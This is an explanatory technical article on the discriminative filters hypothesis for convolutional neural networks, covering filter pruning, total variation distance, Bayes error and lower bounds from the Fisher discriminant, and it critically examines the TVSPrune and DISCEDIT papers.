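# The discriminative filters hypothesis: do trained convolutional networks contain filters that separate classes, and do those filters drive predictions?

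## What does the discriminative filters hypothesis say?

The discriminative filters hypothesis is a conjecture about convolutional neural networks, which are image-recognition programs that learn from labelled examples. It proposes that a well-trained network contains some filters (internal components) whose outputs differ between classes of image, and others whose outputs are much the same whatever the image shows. It also proposes that the network's predictions depend on the filters that separate classes, and that the rest are dispensable. *TVSPrune*, a paper by Murti, Narshana and Bhattacharyya, introduced the hypothesis at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. The paper was about making networks smaller, and the question of how networks reach their predictions became prominent a year later.

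### From filters to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A filter is a small block of learned weights that slides over this grid. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies each of the patch's 75 numbers by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a learned constant called the bias. The result is a single number, which tends to be large where the patch resembles the pattern stored in the weights. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so it turns the image into a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called the filter's feature map.

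A layer holds many filters, and each produces its own feature map. In the lecture's example the first layer has six filters, and its six maps, with negative values set to zero, form the input to the next layer. A filter in that second layer therefore has six slices of weights, one for each incoming map. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, write the output of filter c as a sum over the incoming maps:

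Y_c = Σ_i Φ_i ⋆ W_ci

Here Φ_i is the i-th incoming map, W_ci is the slice of filter c that applies to it, and ⋆ is the sliding multiplication. After the first layer, every feature map therefore combines all the maps from the previous layer. At the end of the network, fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turn the last maps into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

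This design does not assign filters to classes. Training adjusts all the weights together until the scores agree with the labels, and the filters come to detect whatever patterns help with that. First-layer filters often become detectors of edges and colour contrasts, according to Li and colleagues, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters. An edge detector could easily produce similar outputs for cats and trucks and still supply information that later layers use.

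### Ablation, pruning and fine-tuning

Researchers use ablation to find out what a filter contributes. They switch it off or replace its output and look at how the predictions change. Pruning permanently removes parts of the network, usually to save memory and computing time. Murti and Bhattacharyya, in *DISCEDIT* (2024), distinguish unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights, from structured pruning, which deletes whole filters or neurons and so speeds up a network without special hardware or software.

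Deleting a filter also deletes the weights in the next layer that applied to its map. Suppose the six filters in the lecture's example feed a second layer of ten filters, each 5 by 5 by 6. The two layers have 1,966 parameters (weights and biases) in total. Deleting one first-layer filter removes its 76 parameters and 25 weights from each of the ten second-layer filters, for a total of 326 parameters. The sparsity of the two layers, meaning the share of parameters removed, is about 17%.

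After pruning, engineers often fine-tune the smaller network, which means training it a little further. This improves accuracy, but the remaining filters may learn to compensate for the deleted ones, so high accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence about whether the deleted filters mattered before. Accuracy measured after pruning but before fine-tuning is a better test of the hypothesis.

Most of the experiments use a few standard datasets and networks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its companion, CIFAR-100, is the same size but has 100 classes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, normally used in a version with 1,000 classes. The VGG networks, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully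 connected layers. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones. ResNets have shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. This ties the filters of different layers together and makes some of them awkward to remove.

According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers, which have a different design, took over from 2021. The hypothesis concerns convolutional networks, although Murti and Bhattacharyya also tried their method on a small vision transformer.

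### One filter and its cats

A filter deep inside a network trained on CIFAR-10 produces one feature map for each image. The test set contains 1,000 images of cats and 9,000 of other things. Adding up the entries of each feature map reduces it to a single number, a shortcut that Murti and Bhattacharyya use in some of their experiments. The 1,000 numbers for cats are a sample from the filter's class-conditional distribution for cats, and the other 9,000 are a sample from its class-complement distribution.

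Suppose the filter's outputs for cat images all lie between 30 and 50, and those for other images between 0 and 20. The distributions do not overlap, so the output alone is enough to tell cats from non-cats without error. Now suppose the distributions overlap, with 90% of the cat images (900 of 1,000) and 10% of the others (900 of 9,000) scoring above 25. The output is still a good clue to whether an image shows a cat, but using it alone will sometimes misclassify an image.

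For a useless clue, let half the cats and half the other images score above 25, and let the two groups match in the same way at every other cut-off. The histograms lie on top of each other. The filter may be responding strongly, and to something quite definite in the image, but its output gives no help in deciding whether the image shows a cat. If the same holds for the other nine classes, the filter is non-discriminative. (The formal measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.)

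Real filters fall anywhere along this range, so calling a filter "discriminative" requires choosing a threshold. The label also depends on the class, since a filter can separate ships from everything else and be useless for distinguishing cats from other classes.

### Two wordings

The 2023 version of the hypothesis is that a well-trained model contains discriminative filters, and that any filters that are not discriminative "can be pruned without impacting the predictive performance of the classifier". The idea of scoring filters by class separation already existed. *Rethinking Class-Discrimination Based CNN Channel Pruning* (2020) compared several textbook statistics, including the distance between two class means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. *Filter Pruning via Feature Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* judged a filter's redundancy by how consistently it responded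 to a class. Murti and colleagues turned a scoring rule into a general claim about trained networks that others can test.

In 2024 Murti and Bhattacharyya restated the hypothesis, crediting it to the earlier paper. In their restatement, well-trained classifiers have "a mix" of discriminative and non-discriminative filters, and the discriminative ones "are important to model predictions". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that these filters are "essential to prediction". They no longer state that non-discriminative filters can be removed without harm, although their pruning algorithm still depends on it.

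Neither wording specifies how accurate a network must be to count as well-trained. The networks in the 2024 experiments give some idea of the standard. VGG16 classified 94% of CIFAR-10 test images and 74% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and a ResNet50 reached 76% on ImageNet. The word "any" in the 2023 version is a bigger problem, because it could mean that each non-discriminative filter can be removed on its own or that all of them can be removed together. If two such filters duplicate each other, a network may still work well after one is removed but fail after both are.

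### Three claims that can come apart

Together, the two wordings make three claims. The existence claim is that trained classifiers contain both discriminative and non-discriminative filters. The removability claim is that the non-discriminative filters can be removed without harming accuracy. The importance claim is that predictions depend on the discriminative filters. Each claim can fail while the other two hold, as toy networks can show. The claims are easy to confuse because a filter that cannot separate classes seems useless to a classifier.

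A non-discriminative filter may not be removable, even in a network that has both kinds of filter and depends on the discriminative ones. For example, a network might classify cats, dogs and ships using three filters, a, b and d, each with an output of +1 or −1. Filter d is discriminative because it gives +1 for ships and −1 for animals. Filters a and b each give +1 for half the images of every class, so neither separates the classes alone. But a and b always agree for cats and always differ for dogs, so a later layer can compute |a + b| − 1, which is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If a is set to zero, the result is 0 for both animals, and the network can no longer tell them apart. Scoring each filter separately would miss this information because it is in the combination of a and b.

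An older paper, *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), examined the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, and counted 105 discriminative filters over 16 object classes, only seven of them for cars. The non-discriminative filters, measured as a group, had an average discriminativeness of 28.8, where the average class score with every filter in place was 69.2. The paper concluded that removing them has a significant impact on the class scores. This is a reason to be wary of inferring that, because a few filters separate the classes, the others do nothing. It doesn't quite refute the removability claim, because the paper used its own measure of discriminativeness instead of the overlap between distributions, and a class score can fall a long way and still be the highest.

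The importance claim can also fail, even when removing the non-discriminative filters is harmless. Suppose there are only two classes, cats and dogs, and d now gives +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a and b as before. The network predicts "cat" whenever |a + b| − 1 + 2d is positive. With all three filters, the sum is 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. Removing a and b changes these sums to 1 and −3, so the predictions stay the same and the non-discriminative filters are removable. Removing d instead gives 1 and −1, so the network is still always right without the filter that separates the classes perfectly.

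Duplication has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a network has two copies of a good cat filter, ablating just one may change nothing. Levin and Singer (2025), in *CoSeP*, criticise pruning methods that score filters independently, because the filters these methods keep may include several that capture similar patterns and none that capture others.

The existence claim is the easiest to make false while keeping the importance and removability claims true. Suppose a network has ten filters, one per class, each of which outputs 5 for images of its own class and 1 for all others, and each output serves directly as that class's score. The existence claim fails because it requires a mix of discriminative and non-discriminative filters, and every filter here is discriminative. The importance claim holds because deleting a filter gives its class a score of 0 on every image, so the network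 never predicts that class. The removability claim holds trivially because there are no non-discriminative filters to remove.

None of these toy examples resembles a real VGG16, and training may well favour networks in which the three claims hold together, but it takes experiments to establish that. A histogram of separation scores is evidence about existence only. Testing removability requires removing the non-discriminative filters, and testing importance requires removing the discriminative ones.

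### A compression problem with a wider use

The hypothesis started as a way to choose which filters to prune from a network when its training data and loss function are unavailable. Many pruning methods estimate how much removing a filter would change the loss (the measure of error that training minimised), which requires the loss function and labelled data. Fine-tuning afterwards also requires data. But people often want to prune a network that someone else trained, and Kashyap and colleagues point out that models with downloadable weights rarely come with their training data or loss function. They cite privacy and security concerns among the reasons.

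To get around the problem, Murti and colleagues proposed distributional pruning, which requires only new images drawn from the same distributions as the original data. If the removability claim is true, one can pass these images through the network, find the filters that fail to separate the classes and delete them, without computing gradients or retraining. The 2023 paper reports that in some cases this removed up to 60% of parameters with a 2% loss of accuracy.

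In their 2024 experiments, Murti and Bhattacharyya used held-out images instead of the training set. For CIFAR-10, they scored filters on 4,000 test images and measured accuracy on the other 6,000. The method works without the original training images but still needs similar images sorted by class, so the 2023 paper's term for its goal, "data-free", is slightly too strong.

A good pruning rule is also a theory of which parts of a network matter, so research on compression can help with interpretability. Murti and Bhattacharyya present their 2024 work as a step toward finding the components that contribute most to predictions. If the importance claim were true, one could find the filters that drive "cat" predictions by comparing filter outputs on cat and non-cat images, which takes much less compute than ablating filters one at a time.

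The two uses require different evidence. An engineer only needs the pruned network to work, but someone explaining a prediction has to know what the original network relied on. Successful pruning doesn't always show this. For example, the cat-and-dog network above works without a and b, and it also works without d.

Some of the same researchers have since tried a measure of importance that does not use classes. In *ModHiFi*, Kashyap and colleagues score each term in the sum Y_c, one for each incoming map, by how well it can reconstruct the whole sum when suitably rescaled. Terms that do this well count as high-fidelity. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, adding slight random noise to 20% of the high-fidelity components reduced accuracy by about 12%, while adding the same noise to 80% of the other components reduced it by about 1%. This is good evidence that accuracy can depend on a small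 part of a network, but it is weaker support for the discriminative filters hypothesis, because the score used to find those components does not compare classes.

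## What does it mean for a filter to separate classes?

In the cat example, 90% of cat images and 10% of other images scored above 25. That gap of 80 percentage points is a rough measure of how well the filter separates cats from the rest, but it depends on the choice of 25. The total variation distance removes this dependence by taking the largest gap that any choice could give. For two distributions P and Q, it is

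TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here A can be any set of outputs, such as "above 25" or "between 3 and 7", and P(A) is the probability that an output drawn from P falls in that set.

A short proof in the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), from a course on robust statistics, identifies the best A: it consists of all the outputs that are more likely under P than under Q. If you draw the two histograms with a total area of 1 each, these are the places where the cat bars are taller. The extra area of the cat histogram there is the TV distance. Since the other histogram has the same total area, it must have an equal excess elsewhere, so TV is half the area between the two curves:

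TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The histograms share an area of 1 − TV. For two bell curves of equal width, TV is about 0.38 when their means are one standard deviation apart, 0.68 at two and 0.87 at three.

TV doesn't depend on the scale of a filter's outputs or on whether a class raises or lowers them. Doubling all the outputs leaves TV unchanged, and a filter that is active for everything except cats has a TV of 1, as does a filter that is active only for cats. The size of the gap doesn't matter either, as long as the distributions don't overlap. A filter that always outputs 5.01 for cats and 5.00 for other images also has a TV of 1, although its class selectivity index, which compares average responses, would be near zero.

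### Guessing the class from one output

TV also determines how well anyone could classify images from the filter's output alone. Suppose cats and non-cats are equally likely, and a guesser sees only the output. Any guessing strategy amounts to picking a set A of outputs and saying "cat" whenever the output is in A. The guesser is wrong about cats outside A and non-cats inside it, so the error rate is

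½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½ − ½(P(A) − Q(A))

To make the error as small as possible, the guesser should choose the A that makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, and that largest value is TV. The lowest achievable error, called the Bayes error rate and written R, is therefore ½(1 − TV), or

2R = 1 − TV

A low Bayes error means high separation. The guesser can do no better than a coin toss when the TV is 0 and can always be right when the TV is 1. If 25 is the best cut-off for the cat filter, the filter has a TV of 0.8 and a Bayes error of 10%.

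The identity is useful in both directions. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), which is about checking the quality of synthetic data, uses it to estimate TV by estimating the Bayes error. Murti and Bhattacharyya define separation by the Bayes error, but they consider it highly impractical to train a classifier on every filter's feature map, so they look for ways to bound TV from a sample of images.

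### Cats are one image in ten

The derivation assumed equal priors, meaning that cats and non-cats were equally common before anyone looked at the filter. In the CIFAR-10 test set, only one image in ten shows a cat. The error rate of a guesser who says "cat" for outputs in A is then

0.1(1 − P(A)) + 0.9Q(A)

Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 are cats, so a guesser who always says "not a cat" is wrong 10% of the time. Saying "cat" whenever the cat filter's output is above 25 gives no improvement. 900 cats and 900 other images score above that cut-off, so the guesser misses 100 cats and wrongly labels 900 other images as cats, which is 1,000 mistakes, or 10% again. Because other images outnumber cats nine to one, saying "cat" reduces mistakes only for outputs that are more than nine times as likely for a cat image as for another image.

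For a different filter, 80% of cats and no other images score above 25. Its TV is also 0.8, but the guesser makes only 200 mistakes, all of them missed cats, for an error rate of 2%. So TV alone does not determine the Bayes error when the priors are unequal. At a TV of 0.8 and priors of 0.1 and 0.9, the Bayes error can be anything from 2% to 10%.

In *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014), the best decision rule takes the priors into account. Murti and Bhattacharyya state 2R = 1 − TV without mentioning priors and apply it to one class against all the others. Their formulas are consistent if R refers to an artificial test with as many cats as non-cats. This choice is reasonable because, with the natural priors, even a useless filter would have a Bayes error of only 10%. However, R is then not the error rate on the actual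 test set.

### One class, all classes or pairs of classes

With ten classes, a filter has ten TV distances, one for each class against its complement. Murti and Bhattacharyya's definition starts with these. Write P_c for a filter's class-conditional distribution for class c, and Q_c for its class-complement distribution. The filter's "class-c discriminative ability" is

η_c = R(P_c, Q_c)

and its overall "discriminative ability" is the worst of these values:

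η = max_c η_c

The names are confusing because η is an error rate, so an "ability" of 0 is perfect and one of ½ is useless. By the identity, the class with the largest η_c also has the smallest TV, so a filter's overall score depends entirely on the class it separates least well. Murti and Bhattacharyya use η_c to choose which filters to delete when they want a network to stop recognizing one class, and η to choose which filters to keep when pruning.

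In 2023, Murti and colleagues defined separation as the total variation distance between class-conditional distributions. According to the 2024 paper, their algorithm compared classes in pairs, such as cats with dogs. For each pair it used the Fisher discriminant, which for a single number is the squared difference between the two class means divided by the sum of the two variances. It then took the smallest value over all pairs, Δ, and pruned the filter if 1 − e^(−Δ/4), which rises with Δ, was below a threshold. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten classes and 499,500 for 1,000 classes, whereas comparing each class with all the others combined takes only ten or 1,000.

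These criteria can disagree completely about which filters are good. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each filter outputs either 1 ("fires") or 0. One filter fires for every cat and nothing else. Its TV for cats against the rest is 1. Its TV for dogs against the rest is 1/9, because it never fires for dogs but fires for the cats, which are one-ninth of the non-dogs. Its TV is also 1/9 for each of the other eight classes.

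Another filter fires for five of the ten classes. Suppose dogs are among the five and ships are not. The filter fires for every dog and for four-ninths of the other images, so its TV for dogs is 5/9. It fires for no ships and for five-ninths of the other images, so its TV for ships is also 5/9. The table also includes a filter that fires for cats and dogs.

| The filter fires for | Highest TV, class against rest | Lowest TV, class against rest | η | Lowest TV between two classes |
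|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats only | 1 | 1/9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| cats and dogs | 8/9 | 2/9 | 0.39 | 0 |
| five of the ten classes | 5/9 | 5/9 | 0.22 | 0 |

Ranking the filters by their best class puts the cat filter first and the five-class filter last, while ranking them by their worst class, as in the definition of η, reverses the order. The pairwise criterion gives all three filters zero, because each responds identically to at least two classes. All three are also equally useful for guessing the exact class from one filter's output, since a guesser would be right at most 20% of the time with any of them. "Discriminative for one class" and "discriminative for all classes" therefore describe different filters, so a claim about discriminative filters may hold under one meaning but not the other.

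The difference matters for pruning. Murti and Bhattacharyya say their pruning algorithm removes filters that are non-discriminative for all classes. But a filter gets a poor η if it fails to separate even one class. The perfect cat filter would rank near the bottom, and the algorithm might delete it even if no other filter in the layer could tell cats from dogs. The problem gets worse with more classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class has a worst-class TV of 1/999, while a filter that fires for half of the classes has a worst-class TV of about ½.

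A filter can also have a high class-against-rest score without separating the classes that are hardest to tell apart. The cat-and-dog filter does not separate cats from dogs, but its TV for cats is still 8/9 because dogs are only one-ninth of the non-cats. The pairwise criterion would detect this failure because it compares cats with dogs directly.

A filter can do better on the pairwise criterion than on the worst-class criterion, so the pairwise criterion is not always stricter. Suppose there are three classes, and a filter outputs +1 for every dog and half the cats, and −1 for every ship and the other half of the cats. The non-cats are half dogs and half ships, so their outputs have the same distribution as the cats' outputs. The TV for cats against the rest is therefore 0, and the filter fails the worst-class test. The TV is 1 between dogs and ships and ½ between cats and either of the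 other classes, so the filter does moderately well on its worst pair.

In statistics, worst-pair separation usually applies to several measurements at once. *A Max-Min Approach to the Worst-Case Class Separation Problem* addresses this "long-standing" problem by looking for a low-dimensional summary of the data that keeps the closest two classes as far apart as possible. Different dimensions of such a summary can separate different pairs. A single filter, reduced to one number per image, has to separate all 45 pairs of the ten classes by itself, which is hard. Four filters that each fire for five classes can give each class its own pattern of ones and zeros. Together they identify the class perfectly, though each has a worst-pair score of zero. Real filters have graded outputs and rarely score exactly zero, but a low worst-pair score is still poor evidence that a layer would work as well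 without the filter.

### The whole feature map or its sum

A filter outputs a feature map, though the examples so far have treated its output as one number. A 28-by-28 map has 784 numbers. Murti and Bhattacharyya's definition applies to the whole map, written as a list. TV and the Bayes error work the same way for lists as for single numbers, except that A is now a set of possible maps.

Summing a map can destroy the separation. Suppose a filter's map has a single 1, in the top half for every cat and in the bottom half for every dog, with zeros everywhere else. The maps separate cats from dogs perfectly, with a TV of 1. But every map sums to 1, so the TV between the sums is 0.

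The reverse cannot happen. Any set of sums corresponds to a set of maps, namely those that add up to one of the sums, so any gap between classes that shows up in the sums is also available in the maps. Summing can lower TV but never raise it. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, state in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

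I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a feature map, for example by summing its values, can discard information about the class but cannot add any.

Measuring TV on the whole feature map is a problem for early layers. A first-layer filter could have weights that are all zero except for the one that multiplies the green value of the central pixel. Its feature map would be a slightly cropped copy of the image's green channel, in which a person could still recognise most cats and ships. The TV for the whole map would therefore be close to 1 for every class, although the filter detects nothing in particular. The sum of the map measures only how much green light the image contains, which is a poor clue to whether it shows a cat.

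Even random weights can preserve a lot of class information. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network itself was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers. Each probe used all the filters in a layer, so the result doesn't show how well any single filter separates classes, but it does show that class information in a feature map need not come from training. If researchers measured whole maps with an ideal classifier, they might find hardly any non-discriminative filters in the early layers, which would weaken the existence claim for those layers.

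In practice, Murti and Bhattacharyya save memory by using the sums instead of the whole maps. Their main pruning experiments compute scores from the sum and its square, though the square adds no information. Their class-unlearning experiments use the overall magnitude of the map. Both choices discard the map's layout, so a filter with a low score may still have a feature map that separates the classes well. The next layer, which receives the whole map, can still respond to local patterns in it.

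Alain and Bengio's results for a larger network suggest how much the choice can matter. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pooled each channel over all positions into a single number, and trained probes to predict which of the 1,000 classes an image belonged to. The probes were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. But the later blocks get all their information about the image from the first block's output. By the data-processing inequality, that output, taken whole, must contain at least as much information about the class as the last block's output does. So the information was already there after the first block, and either pooling removed it or a linear probe could not extract it. (The argument covers the block's 256 channels together, and any one of them might still contain very little.)

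A probe can fail to separate classes because of its own limitations, even when no information has been lost. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person could not quickly find the lion in it. TV and the Bayes error assume an ideal classifier, which would have no trouble with the code. A linear classifier and the next layer of a network are both far from ideal.

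An older experiment shows both effects. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained linear classifiers on the layers of an AlexNet-style network to recognise 20 kinds of object. They removed the layout in two ways, by keeping only the largest value in each feature map and by shuffling the positions in the maps, with a new shuffle for each image. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of the images.

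| Layer | Original maps | Shuffled positions | Largest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

In the first layer, shuffling lowered the score by ten points, while keeping only the largest value made almost no difference. Shuffling doesn't change the largest value in a map, so the shuffled maps had at least as much information as the largest values alone. The linear classifier did worse on the shuffled maps because that information was harder to use. In the third layer, keeping only the largest value improved the score, for a similar reason.

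Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the information needed for classification is in which filters respond, not necessarily in where on the map they respond, and that the layout matters less in higher layers. Their fifth-layer results support this, since both ways of removing the layout lowered performance by only three to six points. They kept each map's largest value instead of its sum, so the results do not carry over exactly to Murti and Bhattacharyya's scores. Still, a single number probably represents a map better near the end of a network than near the beginning, so a low separation score is stronger evidence for a late filter than for an early one that its output has little to do with the class.

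## How is class separation estimated from a sample of images?

TV is defined for two complete distributions, but in practice we have only a sample from each. One could estimate TV from the area between the two samples' histograms, but the answer would depend on the width of the bins. Suppose a filter is useless for recognising cats because its outputs have the same distribution for cats and for other images. Murti and Bhattacharyya scored filters for pruning on 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of which about 400 would show cats. With samples of this size, chance differences would produce an apparent TV of about 0.06 with 10 equally likely bins and about 0.15 with 50. If the bins were so narrow that no two images shared one, the apparent TV would be 1, the score of a perfect filter. Bins that are too wide can hide a real difference between the distributions.

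For whole feature maps, histograms are out of the question. Even with only two bins per entry, a 28-by-28 map has 2^784 possible combinations, and almost all of them would be empty. Murti and Bhattacharyya cite a proof that computing TV is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. That difficulty comes from having many variables, so it concerns whole maps and not single numbers. It is awkward even for Gaussian distributions (bell curves) in many dimensions. According to Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, earlier closed-form formulas were accurate only to within a fixed factor, and their own algorithm was needed to reach any chosen accuracy. (This is Arnab Bhattacharyya, not the Chiranjib Bhattacharyya of the pruning papers.)

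*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* reports that estimating TV from a trained classifier's error rate gets easier as the true TV grows. In a toy example where the distributions don't overlap, the estimate is exact at any sample size. But training a classifier for every filter is impractical, so both pruning papers use averages instead.

### Bell curves in the 2023 method

Murti and colleagues assumed that a filter's outputs for each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The 2024 paper describes these Gaussians as spherical, meaning that every entry of the feature map varies independently and by the same amount. This leaves much less to estimate, because a mean and a variance determine the whole distribution.

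Their score, 1 − e^(−Δ/4), comes from the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its square is

H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dx

This never exceeds TV. The difference |√p − √q| is at most √p + √q, so (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|, and half the integral of |p − q| is TV. For two Gaussians with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the integral has a closed form:

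H² = 1 − √(2σ_Pσ_Q / (σ_P² + σ_Q²)) · e^(−F/4)

where F is the Fisher discriminant, (μ_P − μ_Q)² / (σ_P² + σ_Q²). If the standard deviations are equal, the square root is 1 and H² is exactly the 2023 score, with Δ as the smallest F over all pairs of classes. If they are unequal, the score is lower than H², so it is still a lower bound on TV provided the outputs really are Gaussian. (The 2024 paper prints the rule once with e^(−Δ) and once with e^(−Δ/4). The closed form supports the second.)

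For example, suppose a filter's outputs have a mean of 0 for one class and 1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Then F = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and the score is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39. If both distributions are Gaussian, the true TV between them is 0.683.

### Are the outputs Gaussian?

Murti and Bhattacharyya call the Gaussian assumption unrealistic, and they tested it on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They collected the summed outputs of each filter for 100 images of each class and ran the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a sample that departs at least this much from a Gaussian shape if the distribution is Gaussian. They treated a filter's outputs as unlikely to be Gaussian if the lowest p-value across the ten classes was under 0.1, and plotted the results for 15 randomly chosen filters in each layer.

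In layers 10 to 12, the ones nearest the output, the p-values were typically below 0.00001. This result is convincing, because the lowest of a filter's ten p-values would fall that low by chance for only about one filter in 10,000. In layers where the outputs looked more Gaussian, most filters still had at least one class that failed. This result is not convincing, because even if all ten distributions were perfectly Gaussian, at least one p-value would fall below 0.1 about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

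If the entries of a map were jointly Gaussian, their sum would be Gaussian too, so testing the sum was enough to reject the assumption for the whole map.

The normality test result means that the 2023 score has no guarantee in the late layers, where pruning usually works best. The test doesn't measure how wrong the scores were, since a distribution can fail it and still have a TV close to the Gaussian value.

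### A bound without bell curves

The 2024 method replaces the Gaussian assumption with a witness function, f, which turns a filter's output into a number. If the average of f differs between cat images and other images, the two distributions must differ, and the size of the gap gives a lower bound on TV. The proof takes a few lines. Write E_P f and E_Q f for the averages of f under P and Q. Then

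|E_P f − E_Q f| = |∫ (p − q) f dx| ≤ ∫ |p − q| |f| dx

Now split |p − q| into √|p − q| times √|p − q| and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the square of ∫ gh is at most ∫ g² times ∫ h²:

(E_P f − E_Q f)² ≤ ∫ |p − q| dx · ∫ |p − q| f² dx

The first integral on the right is 2TV. In the second, |p − q| is at most p + q, so the integral is at most E_P f² + E_Q f². Rearranging gives

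TV(P, Q) ≥ ½ (E_P f − E_Q f)² / (E_P f² + E_Q f²)

This holds for any distributions and any f for which these averages are finite. Murti and Bhattacharyya's proof has an equals sign where p − q becomes |p − q|. That sign should be an inequality, but the conclusion is the same.

The bound needs the averages of f² in its denominator because, as *Composition of random functions and word reconstruction* (2026) points out, different means or variances do not by themselves keep TV away from zero. Suppose a filter outputs 0 for every image except one cat in a thousand, for which it outputs a million. The average is then 1,000 for cats and 0 for other images, but the TV is only 0.001. The bound stays small because the average of f² is very large.

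The bound is usually lower than the true TV, even with the best witness. If f is +1 wherever p is larger than q and −1 everywhere else, the averages differ by 2TV and f² is always 1, so the bound equals TV². The best witness is (p − q)/(p + q), which gives a bound between TV² and TV. For example, the cat filter's output is above 25 for 90% of cats and 10% of other images. If we record only whether the output is above 25, the TV is 0.8, but the bound from any witness that uses only this information is at most 0.64.

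### From witnesses to the Fisher discriminant

Nobody knows p and q, so in practice f has to come from some simple family. The simplest choice is the output itself, shifted so that zero lies halfway between the two means:

f(x) = x − ½(μ_P + μ_Q)

If a is the difference between the means, the averages of f are a/2 and −a/2. The averages of f² are σ_P² + a²/4 and σ_Q² + a²/4. Putting these into the bound gives

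TV ≥ a² / (2(σ_P² + σ_Q²) + a²) = F / (2 + F)

In the example with means of 0 and 1, F is 2 and the bound is 0.50. This is closer to the true 0.683 than the 0.39 from the Hellinger formula, although it relies on weaker assumptions. For Gaussians of equal width, F/(2 + F) is higher than the Hellinger value when F is below about 5, meaning the means are less than about 3.2 standard deviations apart.

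If x is used without the shift, the bound in the example falls to 0.33. Several printed formulas in the 2024 paper subtract half the difference between the means, but the derivation requires half their sum. If P is the class with mean 0, this error would lower the bound to 0.17.

The same argument works for several features at once, such as the output and its square. If d is the list of differences between the feature averages, and Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices (which record how the features vary together), the best weighted sum of features has

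F = dᵀ(Σ_P + Σ_Q)⁻¹d

and the bound is again F/(2 + F).

The bound is less new than the 2024 paper suggests. Nishiyama (2022) used the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument in *Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance Given Means and Variances* and got the same formula for a single number. The 2024 paper extended the bound to any witness function and applied it to filters.

Both 1 − e^(−F/4) and F/(2 + F) rise with F, so they rank filters in the same order when applied to the same pairs of classes and the same outputs. A cut-off of γ on the Fisher bound matches a cut-off of 1 − e^(−γ/(2 − 2γ)) on the 2023 score, so 0.50 corresponds to 0.39. Murti and Bhattacharyya print a different conversion because of an algebra mistake. Dropping the Gaussian assumption gives the score a firmer meaning but doesn't change which filters get pruned. The extra features can alter the ranking, and so can comparing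 each class with all the others instead of with one class at a time.

### The minimax version

The 2024 paper also derives a bound from the minimax probability machine, a linear classifier designed for the worst case among all distributions with given means and covariances. For a single number, its criterion is

M = |μ_P − μ_Q| / (σ_P + σ_Q)

and the bound is TV ≥ (M / (√2 + M))². In the running example M is 1, so the bound is 0.17, much weaker than the Fisher bound of 0.50. The paper proves that it is never stronger.

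That weakness comes from the proof and not from M. Nishiyama's main theorem, in this notation, is

TV ≥ M² / (1 + M²)

Nishiyama's bound is the best lower bound on TV that two means and two variances can give, because whenever the means differ, some pair of distributions with those values has a TV equal to the bound. It matches the Fisher bound when the standard deviations are equal and beats it otherwise. For means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the Fisher bound is 0.44, the minimax bound in the 2024 paper is 0.17, and Nishiyama's is 0.50. The bound also extends to weighted sums of several features, because each sum is a single number and its TV cannot exceed that of the original output. Pruning methods could therefore use a stronger score with almost no extra computation.

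### Classes that differ only in spread

Sometimes a filter has the same average output for two classes but varies much more for one of them. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian with mean 0 for both classes and variances of 1 and 9. The first class is more likely to produce outputs near zero, and the second is more likely to produce outputs far from zero. The true TV is about 0.48, but F is 0, so the 2023 score and the Fisher bound based on x are both 0.

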